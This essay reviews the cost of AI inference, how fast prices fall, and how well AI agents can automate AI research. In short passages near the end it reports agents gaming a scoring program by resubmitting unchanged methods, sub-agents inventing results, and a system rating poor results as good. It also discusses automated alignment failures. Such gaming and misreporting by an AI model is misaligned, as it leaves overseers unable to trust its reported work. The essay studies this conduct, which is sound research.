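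Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates the hourly cost of AI agents to see whether they are becoming more expensive relative to people. The hourly cost is the cost of running a model on the longest task it completes in half of its attempts, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. Ord used a 2025 METR chart that shows how the length of task a model can do grows with spending. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR often keeps running a model long after its performance has levelled off.

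On that chart, human software engineers cost about $120 an hour however long the task is. Each AI model's hourly cost is lowest at a particular task length and rises for longer tasks. The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of what it could do, and still failed half the time.

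Ord counts a model as close to its plateau when a 10% increase in cost lengthens the tasks it can do by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the task length would multiply the cost by about 1,000. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. But the chart covered few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, which Ord suspects were several times too high.

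Ryan Greenblatt objects that a larger bill may just reflect a larger task. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he separates doing longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost from spending a higher fraction of human cost on the same task. Suppose a person charges $120 an hour, and an AI model does a task that takes the person one hour for $6. If the next model does a ten-hour task for $60, the bill is ten times larger but still 5% of what the person would charge. If it needs $60 for the one-hour task, it costs half as much as the person, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive than the person.

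Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to the length of the task at first, as a person's do, and then to rise faster as the model nears its limit. A more capable model can do longer tasks before its costs start rising faster. He suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from this delay, though he thinks the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably depended partly on learning to spend much more relative to human cost. On tasks that are easy to check, he expects a long middle stretch where spending more still helps, but at a worse rate than for people. For example, a model might need eight times the compute to do a task twice as long. At that rate, an eight-hour task would cost 512 times as much as a one-hour task, or 64 times as much relative to a person.

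Greenblatt illustrated his argument with made-up data, so it shows how costs could rise without AI becoming less competitive, but not that this happened. Ord's figures give Greenblatt's view a little support, because Grok 4 is a later and stronger model than Sonnet 3.5, yet its lowest hourly cost was the same.

Benchmarks offer a cleaner test because their questions stay the same size. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark scores with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose when the cost of running the benchmark stayed fixed. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost fixed cut the rate of progress by about half. On a mock AIME exam and SWE-bench Verified, higher spending accounted for much less of the progress. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more with mathematics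 and software, and that it does not directly raise inference costs, which is nearly the opposite of Ord's view.

The result is a correlation, and some of the extra spending on GPQA paid for larger models instead of longer reasoning. Still, it suggests that the answer to the dispute differs between subjects. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even though the price of reaching any given score fell.

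### Turning expensive reasoning into a cheaper model

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that the high cost of a new ability may not last. Once an expensive model has found good solutions, a developer can train a cheaper one to imitate them, a method called distillation. It might work like this:

1. The developer gives a model many problems and a large budget for each, enough for long reasoning or hundreds of attempts.
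2. A verifier keeps the solutions that succeed and discards the others.
3. The developer picks the shorter solutions, so that the new model learns to reason concisely.
4. The developer trains a smaller model, or the same model, on these solutions.
5. The trained model solves similar problems with fewer tokens or attempts, and the developer repeats the process with harder problems.

DeepMind used a similar cycle to train AlphaGo Zero. Suppose each attempt by a language model costs $1 and succeeds once in a hundred times, so a solution costs $100 on average. Collecting 10,000 solutions costs $1 million. If training on them raises the success rate on similar problems to one in two, a solution costs $2 on average. The developer recovers the $1 million after about 10,000 more problems, not counting the cost of training.

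This works only if the verifier is reliable. A wrong training example can do more harm than a wrong answer to a customer, because it can affect many later answers. If one solution in a hundred is correct, as in the earlier table, and the verifier accepts 5% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the training examples would be correct, and the model would mostly learn from mistakes. For 99% of the examples to be correct, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 10,000 wrong solutions.

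The verifier matters less when the expensive model is usually right. If 90% of its attempts are correct, even a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong solutions produces a training set that is over 99% correct. So a developer can easily make an ability cheaper if the model is already reliable at it, but needs a very good verifier to make the model reliable at something it rarely gets right.

MIRI reports that the cost of running models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks, has been falling by a factor of about 73 each year. Generating reasoning to train the next model also becomes cheaper. MIRI considers this one of the conditions for AI systems to improve their successors, although public data do not directly show whether they are doing so.

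Distillation has limits. Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size will never be good general-purpose agents, however a developer trains them. Heavily distilled models also seem more likely to fail on unfamiliar tasks and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Benchmark results may therefore make the cost of a useful ability appear to fall faster than it does.

### How fast prices fall

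The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very fast. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of five per year. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated the general trend at a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

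In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI raised the estimate to 13 times a year. Their report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, tracks the cost of the cheapest model that can reach a given score. It counts all the tokens a model uses and covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science, chess and other games, according to Pplware's Portuguese account, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. For example, o3 answered 81% of GPQA questions correctly at a cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

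The price in that example fell much faster than average because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost falls by about 66% per quarter at first (a factor of about 75 per year), but by only 32% per quarter after two years (a factor of about 5 per year). Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company with a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they did not test this explanation. They also warn that developers may train models for well-known benchmarks, and that users do not always switch when a cheaper model appears.

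Gundlach and colleagues found a somewhat slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The fall was faster at higher levels of performance, at 31 times a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7 times for the lowest. Epoch AI had earlier reported falls of 9 to 900 times a year, but those figures were for the price per token. A newer model with cheaper tokens may use many more of them, so the cost of a finished task can fall much less.

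Only a small part of the fall comes from cheaper computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If prices fall thirteenfold, that leaves a factor of almost nine to explain. Competition explains some of this, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of the fall they measured, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation. This estimate is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the figure for GPQA, gives it a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year.

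A price cut can also reflect a decision to charge less. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI cut Luna's price for input tokens by 80%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reduced the cost of serving the company's models by 20% by rewriting some of the software that runs them. That saving would explain a cut from $1 to 80 cents, but not to 20 cents.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports much slower price declines, based on 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token of the same models fell by only about 7% a year. After an adjustment for quality, it fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%, and all of that fall came from the greater capability of the models on sale. For completed tasks, the data do not establish any fall in quality-adjusted prices. The results probably differ partly because Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest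 model for a given score, which most customers are not buying.

The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a customer would have to wait for the $100,000 result in the earlier example to cost $1:

| Annual fall in price | Time until the result costs $1 |
|---|---|
| 13 times (Epoch AI, September 2026) | 4.5 years |
| 10 times (Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure) | 5 years |
| 5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | 7 years |
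| 1.7 times (Zhu, quality-adjusted price per token) | 23 years |

Even the 4.5-year estimate assumes that the price keeps falling thirteenfold a year. If the quarterly fall slowed steadily from 66% to 32% over two years and then stayed there, the wait would be nearly six years.

By then the customer would almost certainly be using a different model. If the original model's price fell by 7% a year, the rate Zhu found for unchanged models, the result would still cost over $70,000 on that model after four and a half years. Falling prices are therefore mostly evidence that later models will do better, and give little reason to think that a very large budget would be enough for today's models.

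### How long a large budget takes to use

A larger budget does not remove the wait while a model writes tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, a billion tokens take about 116 days. A lower price per token does not shorten this, although a model that needs fewer tokens will finish sooner.

Faster generation also saves time. Latent Space reports that OpenAI has introduced a mode that makes GPT-5.6 Sol 2.5 times faster. A speedup of that size would cut the 116 days to 46. A tenfold speedup, which OpenAI had hinted at but not yet released, would cut them to 12.

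Many token budgets count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and a model can read many tokens at once. If nine tenths of a billion-token budget went on reading, the writing would take about 12 days. Running tests or waiting for experiments would add to that time.

Parallel copies save time only on work that they can do separately. Suppose a share s of the work has to happen in order, and k copies divide the rest equally. Then

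time with k copies = time with one copy × (s + (1 − s) / k)

Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. For a billion tokens at 100 tokens a second, it gives these times:

| Share of the work that has to happen in order | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 days | 17 minutes |
| 1% | 2.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 10% | 12.6 days | 11.6 days |
| 50% | 58 days | 58 days |

If a tenth of the work has to happen in order, going from 100 copies to 10,000 saves only one day. The real saving is even smaller, because the formula leaves out the time and tokens that copies spend reading each other's results and correcting misunderstandings.

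Claude did the Bun translation file by file, and the work was unusually easy to divide among copies. Up to 64 copies finished in 11 days what would have taken one copy up to 704 days. A long proof may be much harder to divide, because nobody knows which intermediate results it needs until someone has found most of the argument. A copy that starts on a later step too early may use its whole budget proving something that the finished proof does not need.

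## What AI systems still lack for replacing researchers

Research has roughly six steps: choosing a question, designing a test, building it, running it, interpreting the result, and deciding what to do next. Suppose a lab notices that its model tends to agree with users who are wrong. Someone has to decide that this is worth studying, think of an experiment that could reveal the cause, write the code, do the training runs, judge whether the results mean what they seem to mean, and decide whether to continue or start again.

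AI systems build and run experiments well. In recent trials, they did badly at designing tests, interpreting results and deciding what to do next, except where people had defined success as a score. None of these trials let a system choose its own research question, so there is little evidence of how well AI systems can do this.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data no longer resemble the old. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' work as if it were a submission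 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate computers for experiments, and full web access. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the human authors' early ideas.

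The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon when early results were disappointing. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

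Both agents had an AI reviewer that never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent that stops early does better when made to continue. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the data question with a harness that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contributed nothing new.

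More reasoning helped up to a point, since earlier runs of Opus 4.8 without reasoning had produced much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues think more reasoning in each call might help further, but doubt that more time or a larger budget would change the outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, since a system that succeeded half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

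### When the easy improvements have gone

In a trial on AI research described for Redwood Research, Greenblatt set a system built on early-2026 models to improve something that people had already optimised well. Progress was slow, even though the score could be checked easily and with few resources. He believes the system made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week.

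The system spent most of its time on small adjustments. It was not very good at finding ideas, choosing which to investigate, or deciding how much effort each deserved. It also wasted time waiting for many experiments to finish, though Greenblatt thinks better prompting could easily fix some of this.

He had more success with small AI safety projects. On fairly straightforward ones, his system could do work that would take an unaided person a day to a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was still the system's poor judgement. It made questionable choices and sometimes rated results as good when they were not.

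### Ten problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results from Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had failed on the two open questions. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents looked for a way to train a small open model to behave better. The best methods reduced all ten on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

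The agents began with a shared survey of earlier research. Each agent then proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on one another's results. They continued for up to 48 hours, or until scores levelled off.

For each kind of behaviour, the program used three to five benchmarks and calculated

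share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program took the share of the gap that a method closed on each benchmark and combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. This stopped the agents from succeeding by improving on only one benchmark. The program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

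People had thus done much of the difficult work beforehand. They had decided which behaviour mattered and built benchmarks that could detect partial progress. A bad idea cost only half an hour of training, so the agents could try roughly 150 methods for each problem. The two studies divided the work like this:

| Step | Open questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Ten kinds of bad behaviour (Chen and colleagues) |
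|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People |
| Designing the test | Agents, badly | People chose the benchmarks |
| Building and running it | Agents, well | Agents, well |
| Interpreting the result | Agents, badly | A program calculated the score |
| Deciding what to do next | Agents, badly | Agents, with a leaderboard to guide them |

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven problems the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of many noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

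The agents' model use still costs less than a researcher's time. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour costs $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the computers used for training.

The agents needed little originality. When they tried to reduce power-seeking behaviour, 95% of their methods used a well-known approach that trains a model to prefer some answers over others. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference on average, which suggests they could choose a direction well enough by themselves on these problems.

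In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Within about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten behaviours, so the result does not show that Sonnet could have replaced the rest of Anthropic's safety training.

### What the developers report

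AI companies can observe far more research than any outside trial can, but they choose what to measure and publish. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

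Anthropic said in the same month that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

Two months later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounted for about 80% of it.

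AI would then have multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model sped them up about 12 times, though METR considered these answers very weak evidence. If the employees were right, and faster work led directly to faster progress, Amdahl's law would imply that a little over half of the work had not sped up at all. Waiting for experiments could be part of that half. Employees may also have overestimated their speedup, or used it for less important work.

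METR's conclusion is hard to check. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and that METR warned the index measures easy-to-verify tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

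According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of progress has cost more to achieve and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, higher spending may explain much of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI.

But METR's report surprised many people who follow the field. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

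### Minutes of reliable work

Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work, the futurist Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts of these task lengths based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

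Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Part of the remaining gap exists because METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the subject might be up to ten times faster. Even if experts were ten times faster, the forecasts would still be three to four times too high.

The trend over time is harder to interpret. Naam reports that task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts. But employees probably give a better model harder assignments, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, though it might leave out the messy work that interests Naam.

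### How much AI research speeds itself up

A system that does only part of the research can still help to build a better successor. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the strength of this feedback as

feedback = a × b × c

where

- a is how much more efficient algorithms become, in percent, when research effort rises by 1%,
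- b is how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable, and
- c is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the company adds no more people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this would happen if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The actual figure was about 9%, based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity.

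On these numbers, the feedback is about 0.6. An initial improvement of 1 unit would lead to another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. AI would greatly increase the effect of human research, but progress would slow if people stopped adding resources. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. That implies current feedback of only 0.1 to 0.2, so an initial improvement of 1 unit would lead to a total of 1.1 to 1.25.

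Both estimates predate METR's report and depend on data that companies have not fully published. Cunningham and colleagues call theirs a rough calculation and say the feedback has been getting stronger.

Their model also shows why great skill at one kind of research may produce only a brief spurt of progress. If two parts of training cost the same, making one far cheaper can cut the total cost by at most half, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check. Changes to a model's basic design are more expensive to test, so they could become the bottleneck.

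### Whether compute can buy judgement and ideas

A company could easily buy research judgement if it had a reviewer that could reliably pick the best of many complete projects. Suppose it ran 1,000 projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues, spending up to $3 million on model use, and 10 of them deserved publication. A reviewer that passed all 10 but also passed 5% of the others would approve about 60 papers, of which about 50 would be bad. AI reviewers rejected the bad papers in the two case studies, but nobody tested them on a good one, so they may reject everything.

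Greenblatt thinks this sort of judgement comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant subject. He estimates that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If this judgement does come mostly from training, buying more inference for a finished model is the wrong way to improve it.

Extra compute can produce more unusual ideas, but only experiments can show whether they are useful. In two of their experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected proposals until another model judged one original enough. This raised the winning method's originality score from 39 to 64 on one problem and from 42 to 66 on another, well above the scores for human ideas. In behavioural audits, one of the resulting methods worked much better than the ordinary one, and the other worked worse.

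In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI systems have solved specific mathematical problems but have not invented anything like group theory, the study of symmetry that changed much of mathematics. Greenblatt replies that machine learning depends less on such ideas. He thinks AI systems mainly lack the detailed experience that researchers use to judge which experiments are likely to work. For example, he suggests that developers could probably have trained GPT-3 to reason with interesting results, years before anyone did, if they had got enough small technical details right.

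### Costly experiments

Reasoning cannot replace an experiment, and the two often compete for the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company with a fixed number of chips uses more of them to run AI researchers, it has fewer left to test their ideas.

Greenblatt argues that an AI that used expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human experts would in effect match or exceed their research judgement. In early 2026, he thought this was at least several years away at the then-current rate of progress.

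Training a model to use such experiments well is also expensive. If every attempt at a training task involved a $10,000 experiment, 100,000 attempts would cost a billion dollars. Developers can train on much cheaper experiments and hope the skill carries over, as Greenblatt thinks it might. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that a lab can reserve its computers for the most promising ones.

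### Learning over months

A person who works on a subject for six months gets better at it, but an AI model with fixed weights has to rely on whatever remains in its context or notes. With more inference, the model can write more notes and spend longer rereading them, and in the right setting this is enough for it to keep improving. Chen and colleagues started every new attempt with a clean context and a file of earlier results, and their agents' results kept getting better.

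Their agents had clear scores to write down, but lessons from a messy project are harder to record and apply. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents gradually stopped following the original instructions. They also cite an experiment in which leading models kept notes on a complicated board game but played no better after 30 trials.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most skills require practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Simulations would not solve this, because automated researchers could not tell whether they were succeeding at a task they did not yet understand. The argument is strongest for work outside AI companies, such as politics or running a factory. AI research produces large amounts of data inside the companies, and they could retrain their models on it, but that would take training compute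 as well as inference.

### Knowing when a result is wrong

Extra compute works better for finding ordinary mistakes. In the two case studies, copies of the model that worked for the main agent invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught all five. When one agent briefly seemed to have overturned its own conclusion, it checked the statistics and found an error.

The agents were much worse at deciding which problems mattered. Their AI reviewer mentioned the hand-picked data, which the human experts considered the most damaging problem, but listed it among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. Another hundred such reviews would probably have added more complaints without helping the agents decide which were important.

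*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious danger. If research depends on judgements that are hard to check, an AI system and its supervisors may overlook the same errors and become confident in a false conclusion. The paper argues that this could happen even if the system were not trying to deceive anyone. More checks help only if some are likely to catch what the others miss.

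An AI researcher might also learn to pass the check without doing better research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Why weak judgement may matter less than it seems

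Greenblatt often made up for his system's poor judgement by having it do a project much more thoroughly than a person would. A researcher with good judgement might choose the two experiments most likely to settle a question, while a system with poor judgement could run all 50 that seem relevant. This works when the experiments are cheap and the useful ones are among the 50. If each experiment cost $1 million, running all 50 would cost $48 million more than running two.

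A broader reply is that AI research needs less brilliance than people suppose. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that much of the work at AI companies is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". Greenblatt likewise believes that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that engineers with mediocre judgement would greatly speed up that progress if they were fast enough. Some of this work is easy to check, such as rewriting part of a program to run faster without changing its results.

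Developers can also train models directly on small research tasks, such as getting a tiny language model to a given level of accuracy as quickly as possible. In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt said that such tasks are in some ways better for training than mathematics, because a system can measure its partial progress. But he said that today's systems only match mediocre machine-learning researchers, which is not very useful. His argument therefore requires either that the systems' judgement improve moderately or that people keep supplying the ideas.

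People can also mistake a model's weakness for a permanent feature of the task. Suppose reproducing an experiment means meeting 20 requirements, and successive models meet 2, 8 and 17 of them. All three fail, so a test that records only success or failure shows no progress. The ability then seems to appear suddenly when a later model meets all 20. The task would also have looked impossible to train on at first, because nearly every attempt would have been too poor for a checker to rank. AI-written research papers may likewise be improving while reviewers reject them all.

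This is a good reason to score partial progress, and a reason not to assume that research judgement will always be hard to train. But someone can list the requirements for reproducing an experiment because the experiment has already been done. With new research, experts may agree that one paper is better than another but be unable to say in advance what the right paper would contain.

### What a replacement would have to show

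Greenblatt considers AI research fully automated if a company could fire all its human researchers and programmers and its progress would slow by only about 5%. No company is likely to try this, but a smaller test could approximate it.

Testers could choose 30 unpublished research questions in advance and give each one to an AI system and to a group of experienced researchers. Both would have the same budget for experiments and be free to report that an idea had failed. Experts would judge the papers without knowing who had written them, and the testers would publish every result. If the system failed on all 30, its success rate on similar questions would probably be below about 10%, which is far more informative than two failures.

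Testers would repeat the trial with 10 and 100 times the inference budget and the same experiment budget to find out whether the system lacked inference compute. A system that could replace researchers given enough compute should produce more good papers as its inference budget grows, without people choosing among the results or telling it when to start again. It should abandon weak approaches while it still has the resources to try others, and its confidence in its findings should match how often other researchers can reproduce them.

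A longer trial would have to follow the system through several projects in one field, to see whether it learned from the early ones. It would also have to let the system choose its own questions. Judging those choices could take years, since a question that looks unimportant now may turn out to matter.
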